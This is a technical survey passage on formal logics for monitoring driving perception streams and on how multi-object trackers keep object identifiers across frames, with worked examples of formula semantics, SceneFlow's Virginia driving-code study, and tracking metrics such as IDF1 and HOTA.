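The "every… if" formula checks the distance whenever the object is in the list. If the tracker loses pedestrian 9 and later restores the identifier, the check resumes. The "some… and" formula also requires the object to be in the list in every remaining frame. "Every… if" is usually the right choice for keeping clear of pedestrians, since people often walk out of view. "Some… and" suits short periods in which a disappearance would itself be suspicious. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use it for the rule that an object confidently detected as a pedestrian must remain a pedestrian for the next second.

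Their full class requirement needs both forms. In words, a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. For an object that has no class yet, the formula requires that from some frame within the next second onward, there is *always* an object with the same identifier and a class. This is "some… and" under "always", so the object has to stay in the list until the recording ends. A car that receives its class after 0.3 seconds and drives out of view 20 seconds later violates the formula, although it satisfies the requirement in words.

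Changing this part to "every… if" alone would allow too much, because an object could then pass by vanishing within the first second without ever receiving a class. A formula that matches the words has to say that the object is present with a class at some point in that second, and that it has a class whenever it appears afterwards. If $C = 0$ means "no class yet", this is

$$\Diamond\big(\tau - x \le 1 \;\wedge\; \exists b.(b = a \wedge C(b) > 0) \;\wedge\; \Box\,\forall b.(b = a \Rightarrow C(b) > 0)\big).$$

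The KITTI frames don't reveal the problem, because every detection in them already has a class.

### Which frame the absence test uses

The STPL preprint is inconsistent about when an object counts as absent for a frozen variable. Its definition tests whether the identifier is in the *current* frame, even for variables that read a stored frame. Suppose a formula freezes pedestrian 9 in frame 3 and checks $C(a) = \text{pedestrian}$ in frame 4, after the pedestrian has gone. The class stored for frame 3 is "pedestrian", but the definition makes the predicate false because identifier 9 is not in frame 4.

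The pseudocode for the monitor tests the stored frame instead. The predicate is then true, and a frozen object can never count as absent, because the quantifier picked it from the frame that $\zeta$ holds. This fits the purpose of freezing much better, since a formula about what happened around a pedestrian's last known position, for example, has to use that position after the pedestrian has disappeared.

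The class formula gives the same result under both versions because $a = b$ can be true only if the object is in the current frame. Most of the paper's other comparisons between frames also include such a condition. If a formula uses a frozen attribute without one, an engineer would have to check what the software does.

The pseudocode also treats an object as absent if its identifier is greater than the number of objects in the frame. This works if the identifiers in every frame run from 1 upwards without gaps, as the hand-assigned ones in the KITTI frames do, but a tracker that keeps identifiers stable will leave gaps. If object 1 drives away and objects 2 and 3 remain, the frame has two objects, so the pseudocode counts object 3 as absent and object 1 as present. The released software may handle this differently.

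### "Some… if" in the PerceMon formula

The PerceMon formula that mistakenly combines "some" with "if", which Balakrishnan and colleagues call "smooth object trajectories", is also a cross-frame formula. Leaving out the names for stored frames, and with the overlap measured as a share of the object's current box, it reads

$$\forall a.\ \text{previous}\ \exists b.\,(a = b \Rightarrow \text{overlap}(a, b) \ge 0.3).$$

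Any object with a different identifier from $a$ satisfies it, and a frame with two or more objects always contains such an object. The formula can therefore fail only when the previous frame contains fewer than two objects.

The paper's timing experiments used an average of 2, 5 or 10 objects per frame, so the formula was unlikely to fail in them. It would still hold if a car's box jumped from one side of the image to the other, as long as another car was in view.

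The table compares the printed formula with the "some… and" and "every… if" repairs, for an object 7 in the current frame.

| Previous frame contains | "Some… if" (as printed) | "Some… and" | "Every… if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 alone, enough overlap | true | true | true |
| 7 alone, too little overlap | false | false | false |
| 7 and 8, too little overlap for 7 | true | false | false |
| 8 alone | true | false | true |
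| nothing | false | false | true |

Both repairs correct the third row, which is the mistake that matters. They differ only when object 7 was not in the previous frame. The paper refers to "the corresponding bounding box in the previous frame", which implies that there is one. "Some… and" requires that box to exist, so it would fail most of the time on a busy road, where new objects keep arriving.

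The weakness of "every… if" is that it lets a flickering object pass. If the detector finds a car only in every other frame, there are never boxes from two consecutive frames to compare, so the car can jump anywhere without violating the formula. PerceMon's other test formula covers part of this gap. It requires an object detected with confidence above 0.8, and away from the edges of the image, to have been in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. It correctly uses "some… and" because it is meant to test whether the object was present. With that formula in place, "every… if" is the better repair for smooth trajectories.

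Either repair also needs a rule for frame 0, which has no previous frame. PerceMon's appendix doesn't give one. The STPL paper has a weak "previous" operator that is true in the first frame, which would avoid a violation at the start of every recording.

The STPL paper uses the same "some… if" form in its template for checking for the same identifier later: "always, for every $a$, eventually, for some $b$, if $a = b$ then…". Any frame with a second object satisfies the template immediately. The paper's numbered requirements don't follow the template literally. Those that look for the same object in another frame use "some… and" or "every… if".

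### The unique-identifier assumption

A correct formula still compares numbers, and these numbers stand for real objects only under STPL's assumption of unique identifiers. Part of this assumption is that no two detections in one frame share an identifier, since otherwise $C(7)$ would have two values. A program can easily check each frame's list for duplicates.

The assumption across frames is much stronger. An identifier must stay with one real object, and no other object may receive it. STPL's definitions provide no way to detect a violation, because when a formula refers to object 7 in frame 2, the monitor returns whatever the tracker has listed under 7.

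The assumption doesn't require an object's class to stay constant. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treat the detector, the tracker and the classifier as separate modules, so the tracker can correctly give one identifier to an object while the classifier keeps changing its class. This separation lets the class formula test the classifier, but only if the tracker is right. If the identifier moves from a pedestrian to a cyclist, the formula fails even if the classifier labels both correctly.

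A verdict can also be correct when the explanation given for it is wrong. One of the paper's example requirements says that at some point an object is further to the right in the next frame. The paper cites the pedestrian with identifier 3 as evidence that the KITTI frames satisfy it, and explains that the camera was moving left faster than the pedestrian was. But identifier 3 very probably switches from one person to another between frames 0 and 1. The formula is still true because the car with identifier 1 moves from pixel 58 to 61.

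The researchers leave probabilistic reasoning out of scope, and adding it would change the whole logic. In STPL, $a = b$ is either true or false. If the tracker assigned only an 80% probability to two detections showing the same person, $a = b$ would need a probability, and so would every formula built from it with "and", "some" or "always". Instead, the researchers suggest checking the relative positions of objects for signs of wrong identifiers, or replacing identifier equality with a test for overlapping boxes.

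Searching for $a = b$ won't find every formula that depends on the assumption. "For every object, always, it is at least 5 metres away" contains no equality, yet the monitor has to find each object again in every later frame. One version of the STPL rule that cars keep a fixed position relative to the vehicle also depends on the assumption. It compares the intersection of an object's boxes across all frames with their union. If the two are equal, the box never moved. The formula mentions one variable and compares no identifiers, but the monitor needs the identifier to collect the boxes.

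A formula depends on the tracker when a temporal operator comes between a quantifier and a later use of its variable, unless the variable is frozen and the formula uses only its stored attributes.

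## Naming the same entity over time in scene graphs and search patterns

STPL treats each frame as a list of objects, while other languages for driving rules treat it as a *scene graph*. Each vertex is an entity, such as a vehicle, a lane or an intersection, and each edge is a relation between two entities, such as "is in" or "too close". Vertices and edges can have attributes, such as a speed or the colour of a traffic light. Scene graphs suit rules about lanes and right of way, because "the van is in lane 1" is an edge that a formula can use directly. But each graph describes a single frame, so a rule about one van over several frames needs a way to find the van's vertex in the next graph.

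### A van, then a car

The Scene Graph Safety Monitor, which Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, has no way to do this. It first runs a query that reduces each graph to true or false. One section of Virginia's driving code forbids following another vehicle more closely than is reasonable. For this rule, the query collects every entity to which the monitored vehicle, called *ego*, has a "too close" edge, and tests whether there are any:

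$$\text{tooClose} \;=\; |\text{relSet}(\text{Ego}, \text{"too close"})| > 0.$$

The monitor then evaluates a temporal formula on these true-or-false values. If "following" means being too close in two consecutive frames, and $\bigcirc$ stands for "next", the formula is

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{tooClose} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{tooClose}).$$

*Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a monitor can report a false violation when it doesn't track which vehicle is which. Suppose ego is too close to a van in frame 1, changes lanes, and is too close to a car in frame 2. The condition is true in both frames, so the monitor reports a violation, although ego followed neither vehicle. The query found the van in the first graph and the car in the second, but passed only "true" to the formula each time.

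An engineer could forbid being too close even for one frame, but that would flag every brief approach as well as every real violation. Writing a separate formula for each vehicle would bring back the problem of STL's fixed list.

### How a binding begins, continues and ends

The new language, SceneFlow, adds *symbolic entities*. These are variables that stand for the same vertex in every frame. With a symbolic entity $e$, the query asks about one vehicle:

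$$\text{tooCloseTo}(e) \;=\; |\text{relSet}(\text{Ego}, \text{"too close"}) \cap \{e\}| > 0,$$

and the rule becomes

$$\neg(\text{tooCloseTo}(e) \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{tooCloseTo}(e)).$$

The engineer writes no quantifier and no "always", because the language supplies both. In every frame, the monitor starts a new copy of the formula for each vertex that $e$ could stand for, and evaluates that copy from then on. This has the same effect as "always, for every" in STPL, so the rule also covers vehicles that arrive late. For the van and the car, the monitor starts four copies:

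| Copy starts in | $e$ | Too close in frame 1? | Too close in frame 2? | State after frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | van | yes | no | satisfied |
| Frame 1 | car | no | not checked | satisfied since frame 1 |
| Frame 2 | van | – | no | satisfied |
| Frame 2 | car | – | yes | still open |

No copy reports a violation. If ego is still too close to the car in frame 3, the last copy will report one and log which car it was.

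An engineer can let a variable bind only to certain vertices, such as vehicles that the sensors observe in the current frame. Woodlief and colleagues did this throughout their study. Ego could not be expected to yield to a vehicle that nobody can see yet.

A binding can continue only if its vertex still exists. SceneFlow therefore requires the program that builds the graphs to keep every entity that has appeared as the same vertex in all later graphs. An entity that is out of view keeps its *static* properties, such as which lane merges into which, and loses its *dynamic* ones, such as the colour of a traffic light. Each implementation must define which properties are static.

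This makes less difference for moving vehicles than it might seem. A "too close" edge depends on position, so it should be dynamic. If the detector misses the van for one frame, the van's vertex stays in the graph but the edge disappears, and the copy tracking the van ends as satisfied. When the van reappears, a new copy starts counting from the beginning. The study's longer definition of following is 50 consecutive frames, or 2.5 seconds, so one missed frame in every 50 would hide a violation indefinitely.

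In SceneFlow, a binding ends when later frames can no longer change the copy's verdict, or when the recording stops. Copies still open at the end don't count as violations, which is more lenient than the usual reading of "eventually" on a finite recording. A rule that a vehicle must eventually leave the intersection could never be violated, because a further frame might always have satisfied it.

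A formula can also bind several entities. The rule for yielding at a stop sign uses $e_1$ for the vehicle that arrives first, $e_2$ for the one that arrives second, and a third variable for the intersection, since both vehicles must be at the same one. If $e_1$ is at the intersection and $e_2$ arrives in the next frame, then $e_2$ must wait at the edge until $e_1$ is no longer at the intersection. The rule applies only to pairs whose arrival the monitor has observed. If both vehicles are already waiting when the recording begins, either can go first without violating the rule.

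A missed detection can change this verdict in either direction, assuming the edges that place a vehicle at the intersection are dynamic. If the detector loses $e_1$, the formula treats it as gone, and $e_2$ may drive on. If the detector loses $e_2$ while $e_2$ is waiting, $e_2$ is no longer "at the intersection" and the monitor reports a violation, although the vehicle hasn't moved.

### The Virginia driving code

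To find out how often rules need this kind of binding, Woodlief and colleagues classified all 207 sections of the chapter on traffic regulation in Virginia's driving code.

| Group | Sections |
|---|---|
| Do not apply to automated vehicles | 93 |
| Fully expressible with the earlier monitor | 87 |
| Partly expressible with the earlier monitor, fully with SceneFlow | 8 |
| Expressible only with SceneFlow | 15 |
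| Too vague for either | 4 |

The earlier monitor can express 87 of the 114 applicable sections in full (76%), and SceneFlow can express 110 (96%). The 23 that need SceneFlow include five of the twelve sections on right of way. The remaining four are vague and include the ban on reckless driving.

These totals come from the researchers' own classification, and the paper gives formulas for only 8 of the 23 sections. One of the eight, section 46.2-846 on which lane to enter after a turn, is also in the paper's list of 87 sections that the earlier monitor can express. Reclassifying it would reduce the 87 to 86 but leave the 110 unchanged.

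Calling a rule "expressible" also assumes that somebody has turned words such as "reasonable" into numbers. Virginia requires drivers to leave at least 3 feet when passing a bicycle. The researchers implemented this as 2 metres between the centres of the vehicle and the bicycle, and no vehicle in the study broke the rule. They then raised the distance to 7 metres so that the monitor would have violations to detect.

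They ran the monitor on three research driving systems, TCP, LAV and InterFuser, in the CARLA simulator. In 30 test runs, the systems committed 45 violations. In 34 of these, the system failed to yield to a vehicle that had reached the intersection first (16 by TCP, 14 by LAV and 4 by InterFuser). Nine were turns into the wrong lane, and two were violations of the 7-metre bicycle rule. Excluding those two, because the 7-metre threshold is artificial, leaves 43. The other vehicles in the simulation failed to yield 69 times. The simulator's public ranking, in which these systems had done well, doesn't take such rules into account.

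Some reported failures to yield depend on how the formula defines "at the intersection". In a separate recorded scenario, the monitor reported three failures to yield by other vehicles. All three arose because a vehicle had stopped several metres before the line and so hadn't claimed its place in the order. The paper doesn't report whether any of the 34 failures have the same cause.

For all of these results, the program that built the graphs read the entities and their identities from the simulator's records, so no tracker was involved. Woodlief and colleagues say that a version working from sensor data would need object tracking or re-identification, and they leave the effect of inaccurate graphs on the monitor to future work. The 45 violations therefore show that the language can be used to find such failures when the identities are perfect, but not how many false reports a real perception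 system would add.

Engineers can also use SceneFlow rules to generate simulated tests. A rule of the form "if this situation arises, then…" is vacuously satisfied in a test where the situation never arises. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates simulations from the "if" part of SceneFlow rules, such as the ego vehicle approaching a bicycle and later being in front of it. By the paper's most detailed measure, these tests cover more than twice as many of the ways the "if" part can come true as those from the best of three other methods.

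### Symbolic entities on real video

In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) apply SceneFlow's symbolic entities to real camera footage. They search 850 driving recordings of 15 seconds each from the Argoverse 2 dataset for events such as a vehicle cutting in front of ego. The formula for this cut-in requires one entity $e$ to be first in the lane to the right, then partly in ego's lane, and finally directly ahead and close. Without the shared variable, three different vehicles could satisfy the three conditions.

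The researchers had to add a tracker because the graph-building program they started from gives an object a new label in each frame. They report that most of the remaining accuracy problems come from tracking quality. They match each track to the dataset's annotations and take positions and speeds from there, so the results don't test perception alone.

### Searching a stream with patterns

*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) adapts regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, for this kind of search. It treats each frame like one letter. A condition in square brackets describes a frame, and conditions written side by side describe consecutive frames, so [car][car] finds two consecutive frames that each contain a car. A vertical bar means "or", and an asterisk means "repeated any number of times". Conditions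 can also be spatial, such as "the boxes of a pedestrian and a car overlap".

One example search looks for a pedestrian who is hidden by a car, comes into clear view, and is then hidden by a car again. It finds 336 matches in the Woven Planet Perception driving dataset. However, the pattern requires only *some* pedestrian in each frame, so a match may involve three different people. A footnote in the paper warns of this. The 2024 language does have variables, but each works only within one frame. "A pedestrian is within 2 metres of a truck", repeated over ten frames, could match a different pedestrian in each. Because of this limit, the search works even on data whose identifiers are unique only within each frame.

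Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams*, add quantifiers whose variables last for the whole pattern. To find the *same* car in two consecutive frames, one writes

$$\exists x \leftarrow [\text{car}].\;x\,x,$$

which means "for some car $x$, $x$ is in one frame and $x$ is in the next". With "for every" in place of "for some", each car in the first frame must also be in the second. The patterns give different results on these pairs of frames, where the numbers are identifiers of cars:

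| First frame | Second frame | [car][car] | Some car $x$: $x\,x$ | Every car $x$: $x\,x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | match | match | match |
| 8 | 12 | match | no match | no match |
| 8 and 12 | 8 | match | match | no match |
| none | 8 | no match | no match | match |

As in STPL, "every" is true when there are no objects to check, so a search for stretches in which all cars stay in view would also return stretches with no cars.

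The researchers used these patterns to train a language model. Their program matches a pattern against labelled driving data and stores the query in English, the frames as text, the frames that match, and an explanation. It produced more than 27,000 examples from 15 query templates and clips of up to 16 frames. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on these examples. Training raised its frame-level F1, which is high only if the model returns most of the correct frames and few wrong ones, from 48.5% to 87.5%. OpenAI's much larger 2025 model, GPT-4.1, scored 84.8%.

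Queries about the same object or all objects over time remained the hardest. The trained model returned exactly the right frames for 53.1% of them, against 82.1% for queries about a sequence of events. This was also the only one of the five query types for which precision (the share of returned frames that are correct) fell during training, from 0.875 to 0.826. Recall (the share of correct frames that the model found) rose from 0.574 to 0.937 over the same period.

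The driving data was labeled by hand, so the experiment does not test the effect of tracker errors. It measures how well a model can follow identifier 8 through a text in which a person has already made sure that 8 always refers to the same car. Anderson and colleagues list dependence on label quality as a limitation.

### Names that last for one scene, and names that cannot be lost

*Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) lets engineers draw a requirement as a graph, so that people without training in logic can discuss it. The vertices have names such as "ego" and "obstacle", and the graph can include conditions such as a minimum distance. The monitor searches the current scene graph for a part with the same entity types and relations, then checks the conditions on that part.

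Only ego is fixed in advance, and every other name applies within a single scene. The pattern for passing an obstacle has five phases, each with its own graph, and "the obstacle" is supposed to be the same object throughout. But no rule carries the match from one phase to the next, so the monitor could match one parked car in the second phase and another in the third.

The names also refer to "some" matching object rather than "every" one. For example, a rule might require the oncoming vehicle to be at least 30 metres away while ego changes lanes. If there are two oncoming vehicles, at 10 and 50 metres, the scene satisfies the rule, because the definition requires only one matching part and the vehicle at 50 metres provides it. The trial program assumes that a scene never contains more than one match, so its result here would depend on which vehicle it found first.

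*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, by Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), has names that do persist. It divides the road into a grid of cells. A name such as $SV$ (ego) or $POV$ (another vehicle) stands for exactly one cell in each frame, namely the cell that the vehicle occupies at that moment, so the name moves with the vehicle. The operator $@_{SV}$ jumps to that cell. A second operator, $\downarrow\! v$, stores the current cell under a new name $v$, which then stays fixed. Together they can express that ego doesn't move between this frame and the next:

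$$@_{SV}\,\downarrow\! v\;\bigcirc\,@_{SV}\,v.$$

Evaluating the formula means jumping to ego's cell, storing it as $v$, moving on one frame, jumping to ego's new cell and testing whether that is $v$. STPL also uses one variable for the old state and another for the new one, but it stores a frame rather than a place. STPL's $a = b$ compares identifiers, whereas $@_a\,b$ means only that $a$ and $b$ are currently in the same cell, which is true of two vehicles that have just collided.

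This logic assigns each name a cell in every frame, so a named vehicle can't leave the grid or go undetected for a frame. The logic also has no quantifier over vehicles, so an engineer has to name each one in advance, much as STL needs a fixed list of signals. These restrictions cause no problems in the researchers' own use of the logic, where a program generates possible movements on a small grid and keeps those that satisfy a formula, for example as test cases. Checking a formula against a perception stream would require a cell for each name in each frame, which a tracker would have to supply for vehicles seen through cameras.

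## How a tracker assigns identifiers and how often it errs

Most trackers for camera images use *tracking by detection*, which means linking boxes that a separate detector has already found. SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, does this from the positions and sizes of the boxes alone, and many later trackers build on it. In each new frame, SORT takes these steps:

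1. It predicts where each track's box should be now, assuming that the object has kept moving at a constant speed in the image.
2. It computes a cost for every pair of a track and a detection. The cost is 1 minus the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and detected boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Boxes that coincide cost 0, and boxes that don't touch cost 1.
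3. It finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm, and rejects pairs that overlap too little.
4. It gives each matched detection its track's identifier and corrects the track's position and speed to fit the detection.
5. It starts a new track, with a new identifier, for each unmatched detection.
6. It ends tracks that have gone unmatched for a set number of frames.

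A new track is tentative until further detections confirm it, which stops many false detections from becoming confirmed tracks. If the perception system outputs only confirmed tracks, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is detected but missing from the stream for the first frame or two, which also affects per-frame formulas.

### A swap caused by one pixel

Suppose tracks 1 and 2 follow two pedestrians whose boxes have the same height and are 60 pixels wide. SORT predicts that box 1 will start at pixel 100 and box 2 at pixel 120. But the vehicle turns slightly, so both people appear 16 pixels further right than predicted. Detection A, the first pedestrian, starts at pixel 116, and detection B, the second, at pixel 136.

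Two such boxes that are $s$ pixels apart share a width of $60 - s$ and together cover $60 + s$, so the cost of a pair is

$$1 - \frac{60 - s}{60 + s}.$$

The table gives the costs for a shift of 16 pixels and for a shift of 17.

| Shift | 1 with A | 2 with B | Total if correct | 1 with B | 2 with A | Total if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.421 | 0.421 | **0.842** | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
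| 17 pixels | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.883 | 0.763 | 0.095 | **0.858** |

The correct assignment has the lower total cost at 16 pixels, but at 17 the swapped assignment does, and the two pedestrians exchange identifiers. No single cost changes by more than 0.03 from 16 to 17 pixels. Detection A lies almost exactly where SORT predicted the second pedestrian would be, and this match outweighs the poor one between track 1 and detection B.

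Requiring a minimum overlap doesn't prevent the error. With a minimum IoU of 0.3, SORT would reject matching track 1 to detection B because their IoU is only 0.24. Identifier 2 would still move to the first pedestrian, and the second pedestrian would get a new identifier. The error also tends to last, because SORT bases its next predictions on the boxes it has just assigned.

Some trackers correct for camera movement by estimating how far the whole image has moved and shifting their predictions to match. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other additions to SORT on videos of streets and shopping centres (MOT17), dense crowds (MOT20) and groups of dancers (DanceTrack). The correction improved the results slightly on all three sets.

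### Finding an object again after it was hidden

SORT keeps a lost track for only one frame, so a pedestrian hidden for longer comes back with a new identifier. Bewley and colleagues accepted this because they considered such cases rare and wanted a fast tracker.

Re-identification needs information that persists through the gap, usually the object's appearance. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, added a neural network that turns the image inside each box into a list of numbers. They trained it on a large collection of photographs of people so that images of the same person give similar lists. When a detection appears after a gap, the tracker compares the detection's list with those stored for lost tracks. This reduced identity switches by 45%.

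Trackers often combine the two kinds of evidence in a single cost:

$$D = \lambda D_{\text{appearance}} + (1 - \lambda) D_{\text{position}}.$$

Yang and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda = 0.7$. How much appearance helps depends on the scene. On DanceTrack, IDF1 (a score for consistent identifiers, defined below) was 62 with position alone, 24 with appearance alone and 66 with both. On MOT17, where people look more distinct, all three versions scored between 85 and 87. *DanceTrack* (2022) uses dancers who look alike because earlier test videos made re-identification too easy. Road workers in identical vests would probably be similarly hard to tell apart.

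An identity switch can also corrupt the stored appearance. In one common scheme, which Yang and colleagues used, the tracker keeps 90% of the old description in each frame and adds 10% from the new detection. After a switch, the wrong person makes up more than half of the description within seven frames ($1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$), or 0.28 seconds at 25 frames per second, and matching by appearance then favours the wrong person.

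Another setting controls how long the tracker keeps a lost track. Before adding appearance, Yang and colleagues compared limits of one and two seconds, and IDF1 changed by less than 0.3 points on each set of videos. But a pedestrian hidden behind a bus for 1.5 seconds can recover their old identifier only under the longer limit. The longer limit also leaves more time for a wrong match. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second stops behind the bus, a constant-speed prediction is 2.8 metres off after two seconds, and someone else may be standing at the predicted position. A formula that follows pedestrians through gaps of a certain length needs a tracker that keeps lost tracks at least that long.

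### Trackers that don't match boxes

*End-to-end* trackers replace the separate steps with one neural network. In a common design, the network stores a list of numbers, called a *track query*, for each object. It uses the query to find the object in the next frame, then updates the query and keeps the same identifier attached to it. Other networks predict the identifier itself, as a classifier predicts a class. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (2026) applies this idea to objects seen by several cameras, using only past and current frames.

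Another group of trackers builds on SAM2, a general model that outlines an object in a video and follows the outline from frame to frame. SAM2 stores a memory of how each object looked in earlier frames. *LiAM-SAM* (Francisco, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) identifies three points at which such a tracker loses identities. The tracker may start two tracks for one object, mix two objects' memories when they touch, or fail to recognise an object that returns. In one of the paper's driving videos, two other cars hid car 2. The plain combination of a detector and SAM2 gave car 2 the new identifier 22 and later confused it with track 0.

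LiAM-SAM addresses all three problems, and its most effective addition is a check on overlapping tracks. If two tracks have moved almost identically, LiAM-SAM deletes the newer one as a duplicate. Otherwise it keeps both, but doesn't save the ambiguous frame to the memory of the less reliable one. On the DanceTrack validation videos, the plain combination had 36,210 identity switches. The other two main improvements reduced this to 13,407, and adding the check reduced it to 1,456.

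The method is fast enough to monitor a recording but too slow for a vehicle whose camera runs at 25 frames per second. On an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, it handled 5 frames per second with 4 objects and 2 with 30. A faster, slightly less accurate version handled 10 and 5 respectively.

*The generator is the tracker* (2026) uses a generative model to paint each object in a persistent colour, which serves as its identifier, without a detector or separate tracker. On DanceTrack, the method scored 44.1 for linking people across frames and 37.6 for finding them, whereas specialised trackers score about 80 for finding them.

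### Identity switches, fragmentation, IDF1 and HOTA

Researchers measure a tracker's errors by comparing its output with human annotations. In each frame, they match a detection to an annotated object only if their boxes overlap enough. A matched pair is a true positive (TP), an annotated object with no match is a false negative (FN), and a detection with no match is a false positive (FP).

Benchmarks count an *identity switch* (IDSW) when an annotated object has a different identifier from the one it had when it was last matched. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) point out in *HOTA* that this definition misses the case in which an identifier moves to another object that had none before. The usual meaning of the term covers both cases.

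Benchmarks count a *fragmentation* when tracking of an object stops and later resumes. *MOT20* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020) counts each such interruption whether or not the object gets its old identifier back. If the identifier changes without a gap, the fragmentation count is zero, even though the object's path is split between two tracks.

The traditional overall score, MOTA, adds identity switches to the detection errors and divides by the number of annotated boxes:

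$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{FN} + \text{FP} + \text{IDSW}}{\text{annotated boxes}}.$$

IDF1 compares whole paths. It pairs each annotated object with at most one track, and each track with at most one object, in the way that leaves the fewest errors. IDTP is the number of boxes that match within these pairs. IDFN counts the remaining annotated boxes and IDFP the remaining detections:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,\text{IDTP}}{2\,\text{IDTP} + \text{IDFP} + \text{IDFN}}.$$

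IDF1 is the number of correctly identified detections divided by the average of the number of annotated boxes and the number of detected boxes (*MOTChallenge*, 2020).

Take one pedestrian who is in view for 100 frames. The detector finds them in every frame, but the tracker gives them identifier 7 in the first 50 frames and identifier 12 in the last 50. IDF1 can pair the pedestrian with only one of the two tracks, so IDTP, IDFN and IDFP are all 50:

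$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2 \times 50}{2 \times 50 + 50 + 50} = 50\%.$$

Detection precision and recall are both 100% because neither depends on identifiers. MOTA does count the identifier change, but only as one error in 100 boxes, so it is 99%.

HOTA, which Luiten and colleagues introduced, combines detection and association. For each true positive $c$, let $\text{TPA}(c)$ be the number of true positives with the same annotated object and the same identifier, including $c$. $\text{FNA}(c)$ is the number of other boxes of that object, and $\text{FPA}(c)$ is the number of other detections with that identifier. At a given overlap threshold,

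$$\text{DetA} = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}, \qquad \text{AssA} = \frac{1}{\text{TP}} \sum_{c} \frac{\text{TPA}(c)}{\text{TPA}(c) + \text{FNA}(c) + \text{FPA}(c)},$$

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}.$$

The final HOTA is the average over 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95. For the pedestrian with two identifiers and perfectly placed boxes, DetA is 1 and AssA is $50/(50 + 50 + 0) = 0.5$, so HOTA is 71%.

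The next table adds three other errors. Detection is perfect in all four cases.

| What happens | Switches counted | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian gets a new identifier halfway through 100 frames | 1 | 99% | 50% | 71% |
| A pedestrian has a wrong identifier in one frame out of 100 | 2 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| A pedestrian leaves after 50 frames, and a new one gets the same identifier for the next 50 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 71% |
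| Two pedestrians swap identifiers halfway through 100 frames | 2 | 99% | 50% | 58% |

MOTA is perfect in the third case, although one track contains two people. IDF1 is 50% whether one person has two identifiers, two people share one, or two people swap identifiers. To tell these cases apart, an engineer can split AssA into *association recall*, which leaves out FPA, and *association precision*, which leaves out FNA. When one person gets a new identifier, recall is 50% and precision is 100%. When two people share an identifier, recall is 100% and precision is 50%. When two people swap identifiers, both are 50%.

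### Current results

FeatureSORT (2024) ranks first in MOTChallenge's *MOT20 Results*, where all trackers use the same supplied detections. Trackers with their own detectors usually do better. They include BoostTrack++ (2024), which leads *Multi-Object Tracking on MOT20*, a community table on Papers With Code 2, and HyperSSM, from *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026).

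For driving, LiAM-SAM has results on BDD100K, a large set of dashcam videos. PB-MOT++ is first in KITTI's official ranking for cars, *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*. *RCT-AD* (2026) describes an end-to-end driving system and reports its tracking results on nuScenes, a set of recordings from a car with several cameras, lidar and radar.

| Benchmark | Tracker | IDF1 | HOTA | Identity switches |
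|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT20, supplied detections | FeatureSORT | 75.1 | 61.3 | 1,081 |
| MOT20, own detector | BoostTrack++ | 82.0 | – | – |
| MOT20, own detector | HyperSSM | – | 65.2 | – |
| DanceTrack | LiAM-SAM | 83.6 | 79.6 | – |
| BDD100K | LiAM-SAM | 73.4 | – | – |
| KITTI, cars | PB-MOT++ | – | 83.2 | – |
| nuScenes | RCT-AD | – | – | 503 |

Trackers have improved quickly on DanceTrack. ByteTrack, a widely used tracker from 2022 that matches boxes, has an IDF1 of 53.9 there. SAM2MOT, another tracker based on SAM2, scores 83.9, slightly above LiAM-SAM. However, its settings were tuned separately for each video, which isn't possible on live data.

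The main nuScenes score, AMOTA, is a weak measure of how well a tracker maintains identity. *RESOLVE* (2026) explains that AMOTA averages MOTA over several operating points, so missed and false detections count as much as identity switches and are usually far more numerous. RCT-AD scores 0.527, while an earlier system, BridgeAD, scores 0.512 and had 544 switches.

FeatureSORT's 1,081 switches on MOT20 reduce its MOTA by only 0.2 percentage points, because the test videos contain 517,426 annotated boxes. At 25 frames per second, those boxes amount to about 20,700 person-seconds, so FeatureSORT makes one switch for every 19 seconds that a person is visible. ByteTrack has fewer switches on the same ranking (680) but a lower IDF1 (70.2). A tracker can only switch the identifiers of people it finds, and ByteTrack finds only 69% of the people's boxes, compared with FeatureSORT's 82%.

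Better detectors won't remove the errors entirely. *Mask What Matters* (2026) compares models that link objects in BDD100K using the annotated boxes, so no object is missed or misplaced. The best model has a HOTA of 93 and still makes 9,018 identity switches.

### From an average to one requirement

The probability that a particular formula receives correct identifiers depends partly on how long it follows an object and how many objects it covers, and none of these scores gives that probability. If switches were independent and evenly spread, then at FeatureSORT's rate there would be a switch about 10% of the time when a formula follows one person for two seconds, and 41% of the time over ten seconds. For a formula that follows 20 people for two seconds, there would be at least one switch 88% of the time. These percentages are probably too high for ordinary driving, because MOT20's crowds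 are much denser than most streets, with an average of 116 people in view in the test videos.

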